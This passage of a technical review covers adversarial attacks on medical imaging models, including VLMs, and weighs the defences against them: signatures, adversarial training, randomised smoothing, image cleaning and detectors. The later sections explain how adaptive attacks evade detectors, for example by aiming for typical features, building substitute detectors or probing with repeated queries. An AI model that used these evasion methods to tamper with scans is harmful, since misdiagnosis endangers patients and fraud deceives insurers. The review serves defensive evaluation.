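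Attackers can also make patches harder to distinguish from the rest of an image. Liu, Chen and Hu do this in *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models* by matching the patch's appearance and frequency spectrum to those of the rest of the image.

Combining two kinds of test could reduce the false alarms. An ordinary marker may look suspicious, but covering it usually shouldn't change the diagnosis. Covering a real lesion should change the diagnosis, but most lesions don't have the noisy texture of a typical patch. A detector could therefore raise an alarm only if an area looks abnormal and covering it changes the model's answer:

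| Area | Looks like a patch? | Does covering it change the answer? | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary side marker | Possibly | Usually not | Usually not |
| Real lesion | Usually not | Yes | Usually not |
| Typical adversarial patch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patch that blends in | Possibly not | Yes | Possibly not |
| Pacemaker mistaken for a mass | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |

The alarm version of Jedi already works this way, although none of these studies tried it on medical images. An alarm in the last row would wrongly report tampering, but the diagnosis would still need checking. The combination is somewhat less protective against patches that blend in, because they can pass the first test. It also needs a reliable way to cover an area, because a black square or a poorly filled-in area could itself change the diagnosis.

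## Relying on verified files and robust models instead of detection

Every detector described so far relies on an image's appearance or a model's response to it, so a pacemaker can trigger a false alarm and a well-blended patch can go undetected. A hospital could instead check whether the file has changed since the scanner made it, or use a model that remains accurate on altered images.

*Deepfake Media Forensics* argues for verified files based on error rates. All detectors sometimes miss fakes and flag genuine images, while a digital signature check always accepts a genuine signature, and forging one is computationally infeasible. The argument concerns AI-generated fakes, but it applies equally to adversarial perturbations. Changing one pixel by one grey level invalidates a signature just as adding a tumour does, so an attacker can't evade the check by making the change fainter.

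### Hashes and digital signatures

SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces a file of any size to a 256-bit fingerprint, and changing a single pixel unpredictably flips about half of the fingerprint's bits. According to *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025), the research repository OpenNeuro hashes DICOM files as they arrive and rechecks them periodically. These checks reveal later changes to a file, but not changes made before the upload.

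An attacker who can replace both the file and its stored hash can defeat this check. A digital signature prevents this because the scanner encrypts the hash h with a private key, and the recipient decrypts it with a matching public key. In the RSA method, which DICOM uses, the signature s and the check are

s = hᵈ mod n  and  h = sᵉ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The numbers n and e are public, and d is secret. In a toy example with n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a hash of 4 gives the signature 4⁷ mod 33 = 16. The recipient computes 16³ mod 33 = 4 and compares it with a fresh hash of the file. If someone has altered the image and its hash is now 9, the two don't match. With real keys, which are hundreds of digits long, nobody can feasibly work out d from n and e.

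DICOM has included signatures since 2001. DICOM (2024) defines a creator signature, which shows that the pixels haven't changed since the device made the image. DICOM (2026) also defines an authorization signature, which shows that the pixels match what a technician or physician approved. The creator signature is optional, even for devices that support it.

In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a 2019 article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues repeated the proposal to store a hash of each image at capture. They thought sufficiently robust models were a long way off, because a defender has to stop every attack. Regulators could require the hashes by extending US rules for clinical laboratories, but hospitals would need systems to record and protect them.

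Few hospitals seem to have such systems. A 2020 review, *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, found that very few imaging devices could sign images. Hospitals had little reason to ask for the feature when their other devices lacked it, which left manufacturers little reason to build it. There was also no accepted way to distribute and renew certificates, the files that link a public key to its owner, across a PACS. One workaround is a small computer that signs each image on its way from the scanner to the archive.

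The DICOM standard also needs updating. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a March 2026 draft (Zhang, Ge and colleagues), explains that most current systems no longer support the certificate format that DICOM signatures use. A correction that retires outdated algorithms is a candidate for DICOM's November 2026 edition, but the larger update has not yet reached public comment. The study of fake X-rays that RSNA publicised in March 2026 still presents signatures at capture as a recommendation.

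### Gaps in file verification

A signature made inside the scanner would have exposed the attack by Mirsky and colleagues, who intercepted CT scans on the hospital network. It would not expose every attack:

| Where the attacker acts | Does the signature check expose the change? |
|---|---|
| In front of the camera, for example with a patch on the lens | No, because the device signs the altered image |
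| Inside the scanner, before signing | No |
| On the network or in the archive | Yes |
| In the memory of the computer running the model, after the check | No |
| Before a patient or another clinic uploads an unsigned image | There is no signature to check |

Some attacks don't need a patch. The *Science* article notes that rotating an image to a particular angle can fool a classifier, and a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) makes the more general point that a valid record of origin doesn't prove that content is true, because the record's value depends on trust in the signer. In the insurance scenarios described earlier, the clinic that profits from the fraud might also control the signing key.

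Legitimate processing can invalidate a signature even if the picture stays the same. Zhang and colleagues note that this can happen when software divides compressed pixel data into different fragments. Under DICOM (2026), a system that forwards an image removes any signatures that may have been broken by permitted format changes, then signs the parts it verified on receipt. The final recipient therefore has to trust every system that forwarded the image.

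If a hospital accepts both signed and unsigned images, an attacker can delete the signature. The hospital can prevent this only by refusing unsigned images, which is impractical while so few devices sign their images. A watermark hidden in the pixels is harder to remove, but according to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, watermarks degrade the image and have no common standard. Watermarks also usually consist of faint high-frequency noise, which might trigger a spectral detector.

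Images from outside the hospital are the hardest to verify. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports that physical media remain a common way to share scans. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends checking the origin of uploaded and referred scans before they guide treatment or payment. For X-rays that arrive without a record of how they were made, *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) proposes a registry that keeps their origin marked as unverified even if the pixels pass every test. A detector may be the only automatic check for these images.

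### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model to answer correctly when an image has been attacked. Mądry and colleagues express the goal as

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

where δ is the perturbation. For each batch of training images, an attack such as PGD searches for the most damaging δ, and the training step then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss on the attacked images. With a ten-step attack, each update takes about eleven passes through the model instead of one. Han, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Light-weight Fine-tuning Method for Defending Adversarial Noise*, describe this as especially expensive for VLMs.

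Xiao, Wu and colleagues, in *DGHFA*, trained small networks to classify tissue slides into nine classes and chest X-rays into two. In their own method, DGHFA, the small network also learns from a larger medical VLM. They tested all the models with AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255:

| Model | Slides, clean | Slides, attacked | X-rays, clean | X-rays, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary training | 92.7% | 44.5% | 78.2% | 29.5% |
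| Small network, PGD adversarial training | 75.8% | 62.7% | 70.2% | 46.7% |
| Small network, DGHFA | 95.8% | 86.3% | 85.4% | 68.4% |
| Large VLM, ordinary fine-tuning | 97.3% | 63.6% | 89.5% | 54.5% |

On X-rays, PGD adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 8.0 percentage points and raised it on attacked images by 17.2 points. It would reduce the total number of errors only if attackers altered more than about 32% of the images (8.0 / (8.0 + 17.2)). Finlayson and colleagues call this an ethical conundrum, because every patient must accept a model that is less accurate on clean images to protect against attacks that may be rare.

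DGHFA makes the trade-off much smaller. It was more accurate on clean images than the ordinary small network, though it was 4.1 points behind the large VLM on X-rays. Attacks still overturned about one in five of its correct X-ray diagnoses.

The ordinary models were surprisingly hard to fool. The small network kept an accuracy of 29.5% on X-rays with perturbations of 8/255, while the accuracy of the classifier that Ma and colleagues attacked fell to 0% at 1/255. If the attacks were too weak, all the accuracies under attack are too high.

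### Randomised smoothing and certified radius

Adversarial training offers no guarantee against a stronger attack, but randomised smoothing does. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier f on each copy, and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the class y with the highest P[f(x + δ) = y], where δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise strength is σ. A small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p_A and the runner-up at most p_B, no change shorter than the certified radius R can alter the system's answer:

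R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32.

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. A 224 by 224 image with three colour channels has 150,528 values, so changing each by one grey level gives a length of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. A radius of 1.5 therefore protects against a change of just under one grey level in every pixel.

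Unlike the certificate for masking described earlier, this one doesn't require the correct diagnosis. A hospital can compute R for the image it receives. If the unaltered original lies within that radius, the system would have given the same answer for both images, though that answer may be wrong.

Noise makes most medical models inaccurate. *PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) addressed this for models like CLIP, which classify an image by comparing its features with those of sentences such as "An X-ray image of a pneumonia patient". PromptSmooth replaces the fixed words around each diagnosis with learned ones and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It first learns these words from 16 labelled images per class, with noise added. It then adjusts them for each test image so that the model classifies noisy copies of that image confidently and consistently.

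Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with at least the stated radius. On slides of colon tissue in nine classes, the results were:

| Radius | Equivalent change to every pixel | PromptSmooth | Without adjustment to each test image | Cleaning with a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 grey levels | 81.8% | 78.2% | 57.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 grey levels | 74.8% | 52.2% | 41.0% |
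| 1.0 | 0.66 grey levels | 48.4% | 26.4% | 26.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.99 grey levels | 45.6% | 17.6% | 16.0% |

Adapting PromptSmooth to each test image improves the results but undermines the guarantee. The proof assumes that the same classifier processes the original and the attacked image, but PromptSmooth would learn different words from each. The version without this step avoids the problem, but its certified accuracy is much lower at the larger radii.

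PromptSmooth did worse on X-rays, where its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 52.8% on a two-class COVID test and 33.4% on a three-class pneumonia test. If the classes were balanced, a model that gave every X-ray the same answer would score 50% and 33% at any radius, so high robustness is of little use without high accuracy.

PromptSmooth took 40 seconds to train and 1.9 seconds to certify each image, compared with 4 minutes 40 seconds per image for the diffusion method. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies of the image. A VLM that took one second to write each answer would need almost three hours to process that many copies, and its answers would have to be sorted into classes before being counted as votes.

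The successor, PromptSmooth++, adapts the image side of the model as well as the text. In *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar (2025) report that this method significantly improves certified accuracy while remaining efficient. One of its two versions also adapts to each test image, which raises the same doubt about the guarantee.

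None of these certificates protects against an ordinary adversarial patch. A 32 by 32 patch that changes each value by 100 grey levels produces a change of length √3,072 × 100/255, or about 21.7, more than 14 times the largest radius in the table. A radius of 1.5 would cover a patch of this size only if the patch changed each value by less than about 7 grey levels.

### Cleaning the image

A third approach is to remove the perturbation before the model processes the image. Diffusion-based cleaning adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a denoiser to rebuild a clean-looking image. The diagnostic model needs no retraining, but the denoiser needs training on medical images. On COVID X-rays at a radius of 0.25, Hussein and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 22.0% with a ready-made diffusion model and 48.4% with a denoiser trained for the task.

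The main danger is that cleaning could erase a faint lesion. Suppose a lesion measures 5 by 5 pixels and is 4 grey levels brighter than its surroundings. Its squared pixel changes add up to 25 × 16 = 400, compared with 50,176 for an attack that changes every pixel of a 224 by 224 image by one grey level. The lesion is the smaller change, so a cleaner can keep it only by recognising its shape, and a network trained on few such lesions might replace it with normal tissue.

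Robust models face the same difficulty. Removing the spot changes the image by about 0.14 on the scale used for certified radii. A smoothed model with a certified radius of 0.25 on an X-ray with this spot must therefore give the same diagnosis when the spot is gone. Adversarial training at 8/255 also allows the attack to erase the spot completely while the image keeps its disease label. Making a model more robust can therefore make it less sensitive to early disease.

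A hospital could limit the risk from cleaning by giving the radiologist the original image and running the model on both the original and the cleaned version. If the answers differed, the hospital could send the case for review, in effect using the cleaner as a detector.

### The case for adding a detector

Detectors have a practical advantage when a hospital buys a closed model, one supplied without access to its parameters. The hospital can't retrain such a model on attacked images or tune its prompts as PromptSmooth does, but it can run a detector that examines only the pixels or compares the model's answers before and after a small change to the image. Detectors that use deep features would need the manufacturer's cooperation. The *Science* article notes that medical software is notoriously hard to update, which favours protection that doesn't change the diagnostic model.

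A detector can also leave a record that someone attempted an attack. When a robust model resists a perturbation, it returns the correct diagnosis and nobody learns that the image was altered, so the attacker can keep trying. If a detector raises an alarm, staff can check the audit log, which records who created, changed or sent each image, and look for other images from the same source. A failed signature check gives a similar warning, but only for signed files. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* recommends several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't expose the whole system, and adds that the log server also needs protection because it is an attractive target.

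## Whether detection survives an attacker who knows the detector

A detector adds protection only if attackers can't easily evade it. Detectors earned their near-perfect scores on medical images against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Critics argue that only adaptive attacks, which are designed to fool the detector too, count as a test. Defenders of detection reply that some detectors have withstood adaptive attacks, that others are hard to attack by design, and that few real attackers would know enough to try.

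The critics' case starts from what an attacker needs. Suppose f(x) is the model's diagnosis of image x, y is the correct diagnosis, s is the anomaly score and t is the detector's threshold. The attacker wins if there is any altered image x′ for which

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i,  f(x′) ≠ y  and  s(x′) ≤ t

An attack that ignores the detector produces an image x′ that stays within the perturbation limit and fools the classifier, but evades the detector only by luck. If the detector flags that image, others that meet all three conditions may still exist. Even if each pixel can change by at most one grey level, a 224 by 224 image has 3^50,176 possible versions, because each pixel can go up, go down or stay the same. Flagging a few of them is therefore little evidence that the detector would flag the rest.

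### How adaptive attacks became the standard

The demand for adaptive tests goes back largely to 2017, when Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* examined ten detectors from seven recent papers. It defined three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detection method and how the defender trained the detector, but doesn't have the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters.

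All ten detectors failed against the perfect-knowledge attacker. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits. Even against a strong attack that was not designed to evade them, six detectors did much worse than their developers had reported. One detector, a network that uses the outputs of the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of simple attacks but only 81% of Carlini-Wagner (CW) attacks, and also flagged 28% of clean images.

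One detector relied on an artifact of its test images: the pixels along the border of handwritten-digit images are almost always completely black, and standard attacks made them slightly brighter. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border. Retinal photographs also have a black surround, so a medical detector could score well for the same reason, and an attacker who noticed this could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged.

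The most resistant detector measured how much the model's output varies when parts of the network are switched off at random. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed against it, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Their second attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust. On CIFAR-10, the second attack needed changes about five times as large, but they were still invisible. Attacks on medical classifiers can work with changes of 0.3 grey levels, so a similar increase would bring the changes to only 1.5 grey levels.

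By 2020, the developers of nearly every new defence had run an adaptive test on it themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had already been tested this way. They bypassed or substantially weakened all thirteen using only known techniques. They concluded that developers often reuse an attack that defeated an older defence without adapting it to the new one. The standard therefore became stricter, and developers now have to run a good adaptive attack rather than just any adaptive attack.

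### Adaptive attacks on medical detectors

Medical detectors might have been an exception, since standard attacks stand out so clearly in their features. Yao and colleagues tested this on retinal photographs and chest X-rays with an attack that changed the diagnosis and also aimed for typical-looking features. The perturbation budget was 1/256, the same as in their standard attacks. With BIM as the underlying attack, the results were:

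| Images | Detector | AUC, standard attack | AUC, adaptive attack | Adaptive attacks flagged at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Mahalanobis distance | 99.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Retina | Kernel density | 99.0% | 74.2% | 20.5% |
| Retina | LID | 99.8% | 78.3% | 40.6% |
| Retina | SVM | 99.5% | 28.6% | 0.0% |
| Retina | Small neural network | 100% | 60.0% | 12.8% |
| Chest X-ray | Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
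| Chest X-ray | Kernel density | 100% | 73.1% | 6.8% |
| Chest X-ray | LID | 100% | 48.6% | 1.8% |
| Chest X-ray | SVM | 100% | 16.7% | 6.9% |
| Chest X-ray | Small neural network | 100% | 31.8% | 0.7% |

With PGD and CW as the underlying attacks, kernel density and LID again scored between about 49% and 82%. The attacks still succeeded against the diagnostic model 99.5% of the time on retinal photographs and at least 90.9% of the time on X-rays.

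Combining the five detectors would not have helped much on the X-rays. Even if each had caught different images, together they would have flagged at most 16.2% of the BIM-based attacks, and they might have flagged far more than 10% of the clean images.

According to Yao and colleagues, the sensitivity of medical features makes standard attacks easy to detect, but it also gives an adaptive attacker room to move the features back among those of clean images. A larger perturbation budget gave the attacker more room to do this, which made the adaptive attack harder to detect.

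The results depended heavily on the quality of the attack. An older adaptive attack aimed specifically at LID still left it with an AUC of 93.4% on retinal photographs, so a team that tried only that attack might have concluded that LID was robust. A longer version of the study, *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023), extended the evaluation to three medical datasets, and its attack again evaded the detectors.

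### What an AUC near zero means

An AUC of 0% means the detector scored every attacked X-ray as more typical than every clean one. The score still separated the two groups perfectly, but in the wrong order, whereas guessing would give an AUC of about 50%.

An attacked image can be closer to its class average than almost any clean image, because real images are rarely average in every respect. Suppose a network has 128 features that vary independently along bell curves. If a detector scores images by their squared Mahalanobis distance from the class average, clean images score about 128, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 128) = 16. Almost no clean image scores below 80. An attacked image that scores 60 is suspiciously close to the average, but a detector that flags only high scores misses it.

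A two-sided threshold might have caught these attacks. In the example, the detector could flag every image that scores below 96 or above 160, two standard deviations either side of the mean. It would raise false alarms on about 5% of clean images, compared with about 2.5% for the upper threshold alone. Reversing the Mahalanobis score on retinal photographs would have raised the AUC from 6.4% to 93.6%.

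Adding a lower threshold to the detector would probably help only temporarily. The attacker had no reason to avoid unusually low scores because the original detector didn't penalise them, but could aim for an ordinary score once it did. Yao and colleagues tested neither the two-sided detector nor an attack on it, so the AUCs near zero show that the original detector failed, but not that Mahalanobis distance is uninformative.

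### Medical Aegis

In *Medical Aegis*, three members of the same team (Yao, He and Zhou, 2021) then built a defence against their own attack. They first measured how far an attack can push the features in different layers of a ResNet-50. With a budget of 4/256 on retinal photographs, an attack could raise the average activity of the last hidden layer by 481%, but that of an early layer by only 7%. They reasoned that an attacker who disguises the features in deep layers would still leave traces in the early ones.

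Medical Aegis has two parts:

- **Cushion** compresses the image as a JPEG before the model reads it. This removes some of the high-frequency detail that attacks exploit. In the feature measurements, fairly strong compression cut the possible increase in the last hidden layer from 481% to 54%.
- **Shield** is a set of small neural networks, one for each diagnosis. When the model makes a diagnosis, the matching network examines features from four layers, from shallow to deep, and decides whether they belong to a clean image of that class. The researchers trained Shield on attacks that they computed against Shield itself.

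They tested the system on retinal photographs and chest X-rays with two diagnostic networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The budget was 16/256, sixteen times that of the earlier adaptive test. The AUCs across all combinations were:

| Adaptive attack | Shield alone | Shield with Cushion |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the features of a real image | 97.5–98.8% | 100% |
| Aims for typical features, as in the earlier study | 96.8–99.0% | 99.9–100% |
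| Uses Shield's own parameters (two versions) | 90.2–92.7% | 98.7–100% |

Cushion also helped older detectors, but not enough. It raised the AUC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.7% to 75.1% against one adaptive attack on retinal photographs, but the detector caught only 16.3% of the attacks at a 10% false-positive rate. The shallow features made the larger difference. In a separate test with VGG-16, a version of Shield that used only the shallowest of its four layers had an AUC of 99.9% against an attacker who knew its parameters, compared with 41.9% for a version that used only the deepest layer.

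JPEG compression at the chosen quality reduced the diagnostic model's score only slightly, from 99.7% to 99.6% in one comparison. However, both tasks involve fairly widespread disease, so the result may not hold for findings that depend on very fine detail.

Medical Aegis is the best evidence that a medical detector can survive an adaptive attack, but some of its results suggest that its adaptive attacks could have been stronger. An attacker who knows the detector can ignore it, so the strongest adaptive attack should be at least as hard to detect as any ordinary one. Yet on chest X-rays with ResNet-50, Shield had an AUC of 89.5% against plain FGSM, slightly lower than against any of the adaptive attacks. Some of the FGSM images may have failed to change the diagnosis, which could make them harder to detect, but Medical Aegis doesn't report success rates alongside the AUCs.

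The complete system shows a similar pattern on retinal photographs. Its AUC was 92.3% against a CW attack that ignored the detector, but at least 98.7% against the adaptive attacks. The comparison isn't exact because this version of CW limits the overall size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. Yao, He and Zhou suspect that Shield overfits the adaptive attacks used in training, in which case a new kind of adaptive attack might be harder to detect.

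JPEG compression also makes the test harder to interpret. Its rounding leaves no useful gradient for an attacker to follow, so the researchers' attacks used an approximation. Tramèr and colleagues warn that such attacks can fail for technical reasons even when the defence is weak.

They also tested a close relative of Shield, a defence that trains a separate detector for each class on attacks against that detector. Its developers had reported 30% accuracy under attack at a 5% false-positive rate, and a better-designed attack reduced this to 11%. That defence didn't use compression or emphasise shallow features, so Medical Aegis could be much stronger. But the drop is a good reason to have an outside team attack Medical Aegis too.

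### The radiology noise test

The second reply to the critics is that some detectors are inherently hard to attack. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska make this argument for their noise test, which adds weak Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a bell curve) to an image and flags the image if the model's prediction moves towards the other diagnosis by more than

θ = 2 · std(t)

where t is the change that the same noise causes in the predictions for clean images, and std(t) is its standard deviation. For example, if std(t) is 0.05, the threshold is 0.10. An X-ray whose predicted probability of pneumonia falls from 0.91 to 0.88 passes. One whose probability falls from 0.60 to 0.15 is probably an attacked image of a healthy lung, and the detector flags it.

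The researchers repeated the test eight times for each image and took the median to avoid relying on one unusual sample of noise. Across four attacks, the mean true-positive rate was 94.8% and the false-positive rate was 3.0%. The lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal photographs with ResNet.

These averages exclude attacks that failed to change the diagnosis. This is reasonable because missing a failed attack does no direct harm. When the researchers included failed attacks in a test on chest X-rays, the detection rate was 86.1%. More importantly, they compared five noise strengths on the test images and reported results for the best ones, which probably makes the averages somewhat optimistic.

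In the paper's discussion, the researchers say that the method's resistance to adaptive attacks depends on how difficult it is to create an attack that survives noise. In the conclusion, they instead refer to "the inability to craft an adaptive attack", but they don't report trying to craft one. They tested the method against FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, none of which takes the noise test into account. They also criticise Mahalanobis distance for being vulnerable to adaptive attacks, although they didn't test their own method against any.

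They acknowledge that the test would be less effective against patches, since faint noise hardly changes a strong local pattern. They expect clinicians to see patches easily in radiological images, but a clinician might mistake one for a marker or an artefact.

### What happened to similar detectors

The idea of disturbing an image and checking whether the prediction changes goes back at least to Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*. Their detector simplifies an image by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing neighbouring pixels. It then compares the model's predictions for the original and simplified versions:

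score = Σ |pᵢ(x) − pᵢ(x_squeezed)|, summed over all classes i

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i. The score is 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if the model is certain of a different answer each time. When attackers ignored the detector, it caught 98% of successful attacks on handwritten digits and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, with false-positive rates between 4% and 8%.

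He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, soon showed that an adaptive attacker could defeat feature squeezing. Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on digits against a stricter version of their detector, then made the detector less predictable by randomly varying how it simplified each image. The attacker's success rates were:

| Attacker's goal | Fixed detector | Random detector | Random detector, attacker prepared for it |
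|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | 68% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| The next digit | 44% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| The least likely digit | 24% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

Randomising the detector helped a great deal until the attacker accounted for it. The attacks also changed the digits so much that they were often unrecognisable. When Xu and colleagues trimmed every change in the finished attacks to at most 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, the attacks on the fixed detector succeeded 1% of the time or less. But trimming can ruin an attack, and one computed within that limit from the start might have done better.

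The closest precedent for the radiology test is even less encouraging. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (*The Odds are Odd*, 2019) also add random noise and measure how the model's scores for different classes change. They detected 99% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a false-positive rate of about 1%, and they said that even an attacker who knew about the detector could not evade it. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 10 hardly changed the detection rate.

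A year later, Tramèr and colleagues attacked this detector on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the altered images. They also attacked a detector that combined a noise test with a check on how easily a further attack could change the prediction. That detector also caught none of the altered images, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet.

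Their explanation applies to noise tests in general. Standard attacks tend to produce images that are either unusually close to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the prediction, or classified with unusually high confidence. Neither is necessary for an attack to work, so an adaptive attacker can look for an image that is misclassified with ordinary confidence and is as stable under noise as a clean image. Running an ordinary attack for more steps doesn't help, because it isn't optimized for these properties.

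Unlike these detectors, the radiology test uses medical images and two diagnoses, and the attacks it faced used perturbations of at most 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 2.5 grey levels. An attack that survives noise may need a larger perturbation. But the test checks only one probability, so an attacker has fewer conditions to satisfy, and medical features are easy to manipulate even with perturbations of 1/256. It would therefore be surprising if the test withstood a well-designed adaptive attack, although nobody has yet shown that it fails.

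### What a fair test must report

The most useful result is the share of attacks that defeat the model and the detector together:

joint success rate = attacked images that get a wrong diagnosis and pass the detector / all attacked images

The detection rate alone can mislead in either direction. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 correctly diagnosed X-rays. In one test, all 1,000 get a wrong diagnosis and the detector flags 950. In another, only 50 get a wrong diagnosis and the detector flags none. The detection rates are 95% and 0%, but the joint success rate, the share of images that are both misdiagnosed and unflagged, is 5% in both. In the second test, the attacker evaded the detector only by using alterations that mostly left the diagnosis correct.

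Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, testing on more than one dataset, and releasing the code. Seven of the ten detectors they examined had no released code. *Learning to Verify* (2026) adds that researchers should attack each detector directly, check that the altered images stay within the stated perturbation budget, and report how often the attacks succeed. Otherwise, a detector may appear robust only because the attack was weak.

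Removing the limit on how much an attacker may change the image can reveal weak attacks. Almost every attack should then succeed, because the attacker could replace the image with a clean one of another diagnosis. An attack that still fails has a technical problem, and its failure under a tight limit isn't evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues also caution against relying on a standard set of attacks such as AutoAttack, which can't be applied directly to many detectors.

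The main medical studies meet these requirements only in part:

| Requirement | Yao and colleagues, adaptive attack | *Medical Aegis* | Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack aimed at the detector | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of medical image | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Attack success rates | Yes | Not alongside the AUCs | Yes |
| False-positive rate at which they report detection | 10% | 10%, for one kind of adaptive attack | About 3% on average |

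None of them gives a true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. In a hospital that processed 1,000 clean scans a day, a 10% false-positive rate would produce 100 false alarms a day, while a 1% rate would produce 10. Reporting is improving elsewhere. For example, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes an adaptive evaluation among its main results.

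### When partial knowledge is realistic

A perfect-knowledge test may seem too demanding for medicine. A dermatologist who alters images to defraud an insurer probably has no access to the insurer's detector and may not know that it exists. The standard detection rates could be a fair estimate for an attacker who uses ready-made software and submits only a few images.

An attacker can evade a detector without knowing its parameters, however. Carlini and Wagner split the handwritten digits that a kernel density detector would normally use, giving 5% to the attacker and 95% to the defender. The attacker built a substitute detector from the 5%, and attacks on the substitute worked just as well on the real one. Hospitals often use public networks and similar image collections, so an attacker could probably build a reasonable substitute for a medical detector too.

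Yao and colleagues found a similar result in medical images when they tried their adaptive attack in the transfer test described earlier, in which the attacker knew only the architecture of the diagnostic model. With ResNet-50, the attack reduced the AUC of Mahalanobis distance to 9.1% and that of LID to 68.0%. With VGG-16, the figures were 18.2% and 64.6%. The missing information made the attack less reliable, and it changed the diagnosis 68.2% of the time on ResNet-50 and 73.2% on VGG-16. An attack that ignored the detectors changed it 83.2% and 88.6% of the time, respectively.

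An attacker who doesn't know the detection method might still learn from the system's responses. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) asks whether such an attacker can get past Roth and colleagues' noise test by submitting many images and adjusting them. A clinic that regularly sends images to an insurer could see which ones the insurer accepts. A hospital can make this harder by limiting submissions and not telling the sender why it rejected an image.

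Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to detect an attack. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing flagged about 22% of attacks that had failed to fool the model, and about 5% of clean images. If each result were independent, ten failed attempts would trigger at least one alarm about 92% of the time (1 − 0.78¹⁰). Ten clean images from an honest sender would trigger at least one about 40% of the time, so a hospital would have to look for repeated alarms instead of reacting to one. An adaptive attacker would trigger fewer alarms than these figures suggest.

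How much knowledge to assume depends on what the attacker can obtain. If a company sells the same detector to many hospitals, an attacker may be able to get a copy, and an employee may already have one, so it is safer to assume perfect knowledge. Partial knowledge is more realistic when a hospital fits its own detector, keeps the parameters private and limits queries. Even then, the hospital should assume that the attacker knows the general method, because researchers have published most of the methods in detail. It can more safely rely on random choices made afresh for each image, because even someone with a complete copy of the detector can't know them in advance.

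## Whether a detector can tell an attack from ordinary clinical variation

A detector that constantly flags clean images is of little use, even if no attacker can evade it. Hospitals produce unusual images every day, so critics consider a high anomaly score weak evidence of tampering. Defenders reply that a hospital can set the threshold using its own images and check each alarm with a second test.

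Xu and Li distinguish attacks from two harmless causes of a high detector score. One is natural drift, such as the slow ageing of a sensor. The other is an out-of-distribution image, one of a kind missing from the training data. The score alone is usually not enough to identify the cause, and an attacker can hide a perturbation in an image that is already unusual.

### Harmless changes that raise the score

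Given how the detectors work, ordinary clinical changes would probably affect them as follows:

| Harmless change | Feature statistics | Frequency spectrum | Maps of local entropy and edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different scanner or scanner software | Often a large shift | Different noise and sharpness | Little change |
| Sharp or smooth reconstruction | Some shift | Large change in high frequencies | Noise may raise entropy everywhere |
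| Window and level | Often a large shift | Contrast changes at all frequencies | Entropy may change everywhere |
| Resizing | Some shift | Loss of high frequencies | Softer edges |
| Heavy compression | Some shift | Loss of fine detail, added block edges | Block edges |
| Screenshot instead of the original file | Large shift | Effects of resizing and compression | Text, borders and cursors |
| Patient motion | Some shift | Blur, or repeated edges in MRI | Repeated edges |
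| Implants | Often a large shift | Sharp edges at all frequencies | Strong local signal |
| Rare anatomy | Possibly a small shift | Little change | Little change |

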